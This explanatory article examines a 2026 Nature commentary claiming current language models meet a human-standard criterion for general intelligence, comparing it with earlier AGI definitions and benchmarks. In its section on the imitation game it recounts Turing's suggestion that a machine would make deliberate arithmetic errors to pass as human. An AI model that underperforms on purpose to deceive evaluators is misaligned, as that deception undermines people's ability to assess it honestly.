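# The human-standard criterion for AGI in the February 2026 Nature commentary

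## Turing's question and the commentary that answered yes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with broad cognitive ability of the kind people have. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition, and most have treated AGI as something still to come. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it already exists in the form of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They counted a system as generally intelligent if its abilities are broad and deep enough by the standard we apply to individual people. Much of the dispute is about whether that is the right standard.

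The authors start from a question that the British mathematician Alan Turing raised in 1950, and they think Turing would have accepted their answer.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and within a page replaced it with a game. Answering the question would require defining "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

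The game starts with three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman from a separate room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man play against the machine. In the simpler version now called the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

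Turing chose typed conversation because it hides the body and the voice, so a machine loses nothing by not looking human, and because it lets the interrogator bring in almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

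The game rewards resemblance to a person, which Turing recognised as a problem. A machine might do something that should count as thinking but lose because it is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Failure would therefore prove little, although success would still count in a machine's favour. Chen and colleagues go further and drop human likeness from the requirements.

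Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The first prediction came true late. Erika Johnson's account of the commentary for the University of California mentions a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The reception of the commentary showed that the second prediction has not come true yet.

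Turing never used the term AGI, as Johnson notes. It belongs to a much later generation of researchers, who held their first AGI conference in 2008. Pei Wang of Temple University, one of the organisers, told Fast Company Middle East that the added "G" was a signal to people who still wanted to build a thinking machine when mainstream research had turned to building tools. Turing hardly used the word "intelligence" in the 1950 paper either. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out, in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that the word occurs only once after the title, in a passage about designing the machine. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the commentary, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". These complaints are fair as history, because getting from Turing's game to AGI takes several steps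 that Turing did not take himself. They matter less to the commentary's argument, which needs a defensible standard of general intelligence whether or not Turing held it.

### What an LLM is, and how one might infer that it is intelligent

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text and have it predict the next fragment, which is a word or part of a word. They compare the prediction with the fragment that actually follows, adjust the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. They now train many models on images and other data as well. Further training on sample answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. The model writes a reply one fragment at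 a time, each depending on everything before it.

Such a system learns the rules of French grammar and algebra in training, without anyone writing them in, and how it does so remains poorly understood. Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Turing already wanted his game to be open to machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the builders had used a largely experimental method.

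The "general" in AGI contrasts with "narrow". A narrow system does one kind of thing, sometimes far better than any person. A pocket calculator is narrow, and so is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a short definition from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an AGI as able to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, and to cope with novel situations. An LLM is a candidate for AGI because the same network will accept a request to summarise a contract, check a proof or write a limerick. But a system could accept every kind of request and handle most of them badly, so the Nature commentary requires depth within each domain as well as breadth across domains.

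Two ideas from philosophy recur in the debate. One is functionalism, the view that mental properties depend on what a system does and how its states are related, whatever it is made of. A functionalist might define pain as the state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress and avoidance, so a creature with no nerve cells could in principle have it. Turing's paper contains an early version of a similar idea. He observed that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the nineteenth century and never completed, was to be entirely mechanical. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, he reasoned, it cannot matter much that modern computers and nervous systems both use electricity. Anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". Functionalism allows for machine minds but does not imply that any particular machine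 has one. It also differs from the cruder view that having a mind is just a matter of giving the right answers, because it holds that the relations among a system's internal states matter too.

The other idea is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the available evidence. Someone who sees fresh footprints in the snow concludes that a person walked there, though other explanations are possible. We judge each other's minds in much the same way. Turing compared his game to the viva voce, an oral examination in which a teacher questions a student to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". In the passage that Daily Nous reproduces, Chen and colleagues likewise say that we infer understanding in other people from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads, and that we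 should treat artificial systems the same way. But such an inference is sound only if the hypothesis explains the evidence better than the alternatives do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made that point under the same post on the day the commentary came out, arguing that the evidence includes what we know about how a computer produces its answers, as well as the answers themselves.

### The commentary and its authors

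The piece occupies pages 36 to 40 of volume 650 of *Nature*, and its full title ends with "The evidence is clear". It is a Comment, the journal's format for opinion articles, and according to Johnson, *Nature* invited it. The philosopher Martin Peterson, who found it fairly convincing, reminded readers of Daily Nous that a comment is not a peer-reviewed paper. It should therefore be judged on its reasoning and on the results it cites from other people's work.

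The commentary's four authors come from different fields. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning, the study of why systems that learn from data succeed. Leon Bergen, who holds a post in linguistics and computer science, studies how LLMs work. David Danks is a professor of data science, philosophy and policy, with a background in cognitive science. They had debated the question among themselves for about a year. Bergen declared employment at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. This does not count against the reasoning, but it may interest readers because the authors partly blame commercial interests for the confusion about AGI.

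They conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence and that, by reasonable standards, this makes them AGI. Chen put it to Johnson as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The conclusion is about systems that people were already using in early 2026, not future ones. They do not claim that these systems are superintelligent, meaning that they greatly exceed people in almost all cognitive areas. Chen thinks that much of the public argument confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

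### Why so many researchers disagree

Chen and colleagues knew that they were in a minority, and they set out to explain why. As evidence of the disagreement, they cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted of its community for a long study of where AI research was heading (AAAI, 2025). Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, announced the study's publication on 7 March 2025 and reported that it had a panel of 24 experienced researchers, 17 chapters and 475 survey responses. The most widely repeated finding was that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

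Scaling up an approach means using more of the same: larger models, more data, more computing power. The question was thus about the future of a research strategy, and it covered all current approaches. Press reports narrowed it; Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for instance, presented it as a question about scaling up LLMs. Respondents were not considering whether existing systems met the standard we apply to individual people, a criterion published eleven months later. Someone who doubts that more scaling will produce AGI presumably doesn't think AGI has arrived, so the figure does show a disagreement, but not what standard the doubters were using or what they would say about the commentary's.

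The sample has limits. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and a little over half came from North America. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, where the report warns of self-selection bias. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents.

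AI company leaders sounded very different at the time. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, contrasted the survey with statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

The commentary traces the disagreement to three causes. The first, a conceptual one, is that definitions of AGI are ambiguous and inconsistent, so people who seem to dispute a fact are often using the term in different senses. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a news report on the survey, notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*,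 the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev says of the goal that "we don't know what we want".

Emotion is the second cause. The idea of AGI raises fears of displacement and social upheaval, and it threatens the belief that people are uniquely intelligent. Belkin compares this threat with the blows that Copernicus and Darwin dealt to humanity's standing. Turing had already described the reaction as the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences and so we should hope they are impossible. He thought it called for consolation more than refutation. Emotion is a weak explanation for the AAAI respondents' views. The Decoder reports that 70% of them opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, which would be surprising if they were afraid, though they may worry more about their standing than their safety. A motive for denying a claim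 also has no bearing on whether the claim is false.

The third cause is practical, in that commercial interests can distort judgements about whether AGI has arrived. Johnson reports the authors' complaint that industry leaders often judge AGI by profitability, demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries that nobody demands of an individual person. But companies also have a financial reason to talk AGI up. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that companies had made big investments and "they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge offered a milder explanation for the gap between companies and universities, which is that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies.

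Some of the disagreement probably has other causes. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of participants estimated that at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. Symbolic techniques apply fixed rules to explicit statements, as a logic program does. The Decoder also lists abilities that the study's researchers found missing from current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past episodes. A researcher who considers such abilities part of general intelligence can answer no while being calm, disinterested and clear about the terms.

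## How AGI was defined from 2007 to 2025

Several of the definitions that researchers used before 2026 require something the commentary leaves out, such as autonomy, efficient learning or a lasting memory. The earliest, from Mark Gubrud's 1997 article on military technology, required systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Position*, usually called "Levels of AGI", and object that the Legg and Goertzel wording leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?" Later definitions differ widely on both points.

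### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without using humans as the standard. They wanted one measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and they distrusted tests built around human strengths. They point out that mental arithmetic once seemed a hallmark of intelligence but is trivial for a machine. After surveying what psychologists and AI researchers had written, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

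They turn that sentence into mathematics by describing every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it has to discover for itself what earns reward, as a dog does when a trainer hands out treats. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time, which is right in half of the rounds. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

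The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score;
- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the light of the same history;
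- $E$ is the set of all environments that have computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

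The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight of that environment and adds up the results.

The weights must differ, because giving infinitely many environments the same weight would not produce a finite sum. This particular weighting also reflects the view that intelligent behaviour includes preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial can produce the same four numbers followed by 58. Legg and Hutter wanted the score to reward agents for applying this principle.

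A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if its choice differs from the one before. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. In the second, the agent starts at the foot of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in round $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing in round $k$ earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round and earns $2^{-k-1}$. Always resting earns 1/16 in total, and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. The third environment is a game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win. The first two environments are adapted from Legg and Hutter. The program lengths of 3 bits for alternation, 5 for the slide and 20 for chess are invented, and chess would really need far more.

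| Agent | Alternation (weight 1/8) | Slide (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight about 1/1,000,000) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that repeats one action (and rests) everywhere else | 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.002 |
| An agent that acts at random | 1/4 | 9/40 | 0 | 0.038 |
| A planner that alternates and climbs from the start | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.073 |

The chess program comes last, below an agent that acts at random, because chess, the only thing it does well, has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter likewise expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If chess had the same weight as alternation, the chess program would come first, with a score of about 0.127.

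The choice of weights is therefore important and open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, so a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The measure is also hard to apply in practice because no algorithm can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and testing agents on the sample, and Legg and Veness worked on building a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

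Legg and Hutter's measure cannot settle whether AGI has arrived, because it is a scale with no threshold and nobody knows where a person would fall on it. They speculate that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They judge an agent only by its performance, not by whether it "looks intelligent on the inside" or how much computing it uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

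### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new wording on 10 April. The definition matters because OpenAI promises in the charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

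The wording sets two conditions. The systems must be highly autonomous, so a program that gives expert answers but waits for every question would not qualify. They must also beat humans, not just match them, at most of the work that people pay for. No other definition discussed here requires autonomy. The wording does not specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each trade, or whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably did not intend to include manual work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

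Defining AGI by economic value has the advantage that people already measure economic value, but this is different from measuring intelligence. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price. They add that a system could be capable of valuable work but never do it, for example for legal or ethical reasons. A product such as the iPhone can also earn billions without being intelligent.

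OpenAI has varied its wording. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", a much weaker requirement. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and mentions neither autonomy nor work. In April 2026, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, but did not define AGI. The charter still had the original definition in June 2026. The definition matters outside philosophy too, because AGI has played a part in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

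### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that it is a mistake to judge machines by what they can do, because developers can "buy" skill. They can write knowledge of a task into a system, or train it on unlimited examples, and it will then perform well without being able to handle anything else. The planner in the toy example scored highest because it alternated and climbed from the start. Legg and Hutter's formula gives it full credit for that, but Chollet would ask how it came to know what to do.

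Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that they could have learnt many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill may have come from programmers who understood chess, or from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that success at a single task was never evidence of intelligence in a machine, unless the task was to learn a broad range of new ones. This is his answer to the common complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts by deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence as soon as a machine masters it.

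Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the test situations differ from those it practised on (the difficulty of generalisation). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could foresee, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

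The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. In each round of practice on a task, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task, then receives scores and feedback and updates itself. When practice ends, the last skill program handles new situations without the intelligent system. In one of Chollet's examples, the intelligent system is a procedure for training neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network for one particular game. Applied to LLMs, this division would attribute much of what impresses users to training and leave open how intelligent the finished model is. But applying it isn't straightforward, because a finished LLM can still learn a new task from examples in a prompt.

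Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about using humans as the reference. He cites their one-sentence definition as a summary of some 70 earlier ones, but rejects their attempt to place every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale. He argues that any measure needs a range of tasks and that the human range is the only one we know how to assess, so "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." In his view, a fair test should therefore assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with: basic expectations about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and space. On this basis he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that require no language or schooling.

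Later versions of the test apply the same idea to interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the moves a player needs to solve a game it has never seen and compares the total with a human baseline. Leading models scored about 1% at first. Six months later, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which gave the model a better memory. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn efficiently within a new game, but weaker evidence about efficiency as Chollet first defined it, because the move count doesn't reflect how much data the model used before the game began.

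Chollet's definition sets no threshold for AGI, and he says he does not mean to offer the "one true" definition. He wanted a definition that researchers could aim at. But if he is right about chess, no list of impressive results, however long, is enough to establish that an LLM is generally intelligent.

### Claims that LLMs had reached AGI

By 2023 researchers were also asking whether existing machines had achieved AGI. Morris and colleagues cite Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues for the view that the newest language models already showed "sparks" of AGI. That autumn, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there who was by then at Stanford, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that people would come to recognise systems such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as the first true examples of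 AGI, just as they now see ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike its predecessors it could be programmed to do many kinds of calculation.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their argument on generality. A narrow system does only what its engineers planned. The new models could discuss any topic that people write about online and do many kinds of task, from summarising to customer service. They worked in dozens of languages, and some handled images or sound as well as text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on a fifth kind of generality, the ability to follow instructions for a task the designers never thought of. A user can describe the task in a prompt or give a few worked examples, and the model can attempt it without further training. They concluded that the models could perform competently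 at almost any information task that people can do, provided someone can state it in ordinary language and measure the result.

They knew that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple sums, but thought that removing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate project. They also warned against reading too much into exam results. A person who passes a law exam usually has a range of related abilities, whereas developers may have tuned a model narrowly to that type of question. This is close to Chollet's point about chess, but they drew a different conclusion. They thought researchers should improve tests that fail to measure the right thing, and they rejected any further requirement that a system be built in a particular way, such as with explicit symbols.

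The essay anticipates much of the 2026 commentary, including its discussion of why people resist the conclusion that AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested four reasons, which were scepticism about the available tests, loyalty to rival theories, belief in human exceptionalism and worry about the economy. They also set consciousness aside, since no finding about it would change how well a system performs. They say that general intelligence is a matter of many scores rather than a single yes or no, yet their title amounts to a yes. They defend this by pointing to a real break between systems that do a fixed set of tasks and systems that take on whatever people describe to them. That break shows that the models are general, but not that they perform well enough to count as AGI.

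Critics attacked the essay on this point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counted it among many premature announcements of AGI in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). His own definition requires resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's, and he had proposed five tasks to go with it, including explaining a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. The demand for reliability is reasonable, though few people could write that program. Morris and colleagues agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but they did not think a model had reached the required performance if it often made mistakes when writing code or doing mathematics.

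### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the single question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. Legg was among them, sixteen years after the universal measure, and this time systems were compared with people. The group reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify if it is able to do these tasks, even if it has not been deployed. The tests should involve tasks that people value, and the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, not only the end point.

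One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones. The other grades performance against people:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
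| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

Level 0 covers systems with no AI, such as a calculator. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better at a few. In September 2023 the authors judged that the leading language models were competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

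Under this grid, much of the 2023 dispute is about which level to call AGI, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI existed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the term for what the grid calls Emerging AGI, which the models had reached. OpenAI's definition is closest to level 4. "Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI, which nobody had built, as the best match for most earlier uses of the term.

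Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. A test of English writing uses people who are literate and fluent in English, a programming test uses programmers, and a translation test uses translators. Most adults cannot program or translate and would fall below the median of those groups. An ordinary person could easily fail to qualify as Competent across most skilled tasks, so level 2 is a strange threshold for general intelligence of the human kind, though a sensible one for estimating how far a system could do people's jobs.

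The grid has two other difficulties. First, the authors describe their placements as approximate, because no standard set of tests existed to support them. Google DeepMind returned to this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Second, the grid has five grades of performance above level 0 but only two of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their objection seems right, because a system that handles most domains but fails in one differs from both a narrow system and one that handles them all.

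Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability. They describe levels of autonomy based on how people might use a system, and regard the choice of level as a decision about deployment. A highly capable system could therefore be an AGI even if its users used it only as a tool.

### The well-educated adult

The most detailed attempt to specify the human standard came in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "a well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus. They wanted to measure human-level ability rather than economic effect, and explicitly said they were not comparing AI with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

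Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many kinds of test and analysing which results correlate. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

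| Ability | Example of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
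| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that neither had an appreciable ability to learn something new and remember it later, whether a name, the plot of a film or a user's preferred format for a balance sheet. Developers compensate by letting a model work with a very long text at once, so that it can reread what it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is expensive and breaks down when a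 task takes days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can also hide a model's unreliable recall of facts. Both models scored zero out of a possible 4% for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of the full score. Only four of those points were in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, while the other 39 were in memory, vision, hearing and speed. Someone who regards general intelligence mainly as the ability to understand and reason could therefore accept the scores and still think that GPT-5 had most of what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They warn that even a system scoring 90% overall would be badly impaired if the missing 10% were memory storage, and they recommend reporting the full profile of scores along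 with the total.

The comparison with amnesia also gives a reason to doubt the score, because few people would say that an amnesiac, though badly impaired, lacks general intelligence. David Duffy made this argument in the discussion at Daily Nous, where he likened the forgetfulness of LLMs to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Similarly, a deaf adult could lose most of the 10% for auditory processing without being any less intelligent. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree would not be enough. Its tables give scores for the two models but none for people, so they do not show how far below 100% an ordinary well-educated adult would fall.

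Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the equal weights are also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, credits their approach with stating its human reference precisely and building on a long tradition of testing. It also finds that whoever applies the approach must still decide a great deal, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the results. It agrees that the models tested in 2025 fail this standard, because it requires parity across the whole profile. In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores don't cover later models.

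### The definitions compared

The table compares these definitions with the commentary's criterion. In passages quoted by Daily Nous, the commentary accepts that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and denies that intelligence requires autonomy or depends on how efficiently a system learnt. The table omits the "sparks" claim because it was a judgement about particular models, made without a definition that became standard.

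| Definition | Which human is the reference? | Which tasks count? | Is there a threshold? | Is autonomy required? | Does the way of learning matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | None | All computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | No, a continuous scale | The agent must pursue reward, but need not set its own goals | Slow learning can cost reward; the method and the computing used do not matter |
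| OpenAI, 2018 | "Humans", not specified further | Most economically valuable work | Yes, outperforming humans | Yes, "highly autonomous" | No |
| Chollet, 2019 | People, with the knowledge they are born with | A broad range of human tasks that are new to the system | No, a continuous scale | Not a separate condition | Yes, efficient learning is what the definition measures |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | People in general | Information tasks that people can state in language and score | No, a scorecard | No | No, though a system must take on new tasks from instructions |
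| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Adults who have the relevant skill; unskilled people at level 1 | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Several, one for each level | No, autonomy has its own scale | A system must be able to learn; how it does so is irrelevant |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Ten equally weighted cognitive abilities | Yes, 100% | No | A system must retain new information; how it does so is irrelevant |
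| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Individual people | A broad range of cognitive domains, in sufficient depth | No sharp one | No | No |

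## The criterion of February 2026: breadth and depth, judged as in a person

The earlier definitions differ sharply over which human a machine should match, and Chen and colleagues base their criterion on an answer to that question. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". People argue about which tasks this includes, and Chen and colleagues point out that "a human" is ambiguous too.

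### Three readings of "a human"

No person can match the top expert in every task. Marie Curie won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was not an expert in number theory. If "a human" meant the top expert in each task, a machine would have to match both the best chemists and the best number theorists.

It might also mean a composite human, an imagined person who combines the best abilities of many people and is therefore competent at everything. Einstein transformed physics, but he would not qualify because he could not speak Mandarin. Speaking Mandarin is an ordinary skill that hundreds of millions of people have, but nobody has every skill that is ordinary somewhere in the world.

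Finally, it might mean an individual, with the mix of strengths and gaps that every person has. Chen and colleagues choose this reading. They argue that a definition that excludes essentially all humans describes something other than general intelligence, such as ideal expertise or the collective intelligence of many people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers the composite. He told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did.

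Hassabis's definition requires a system to match humanity as a whole, which is more than general intelligence requires. Nobody can learn everything in one lifetime, and Einstein was intelligent without knowing Mandarin, though he could presumably have learnt it. The definition is still a reasonable goal for engineers who want to know whether they have reproduced everything a human brain can do, because the achievements of the whole species show what that type of brain makes possible.

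### Enough breadth and enough depth

In place of the informal definition, Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence means having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability across many domains, and they list mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. A chess program lacks breadth, however well it plays. Depth means strong performance within a domain rather than superficial engagement. A chatbot that could chat about any subject but never solve a problem would lack depth.

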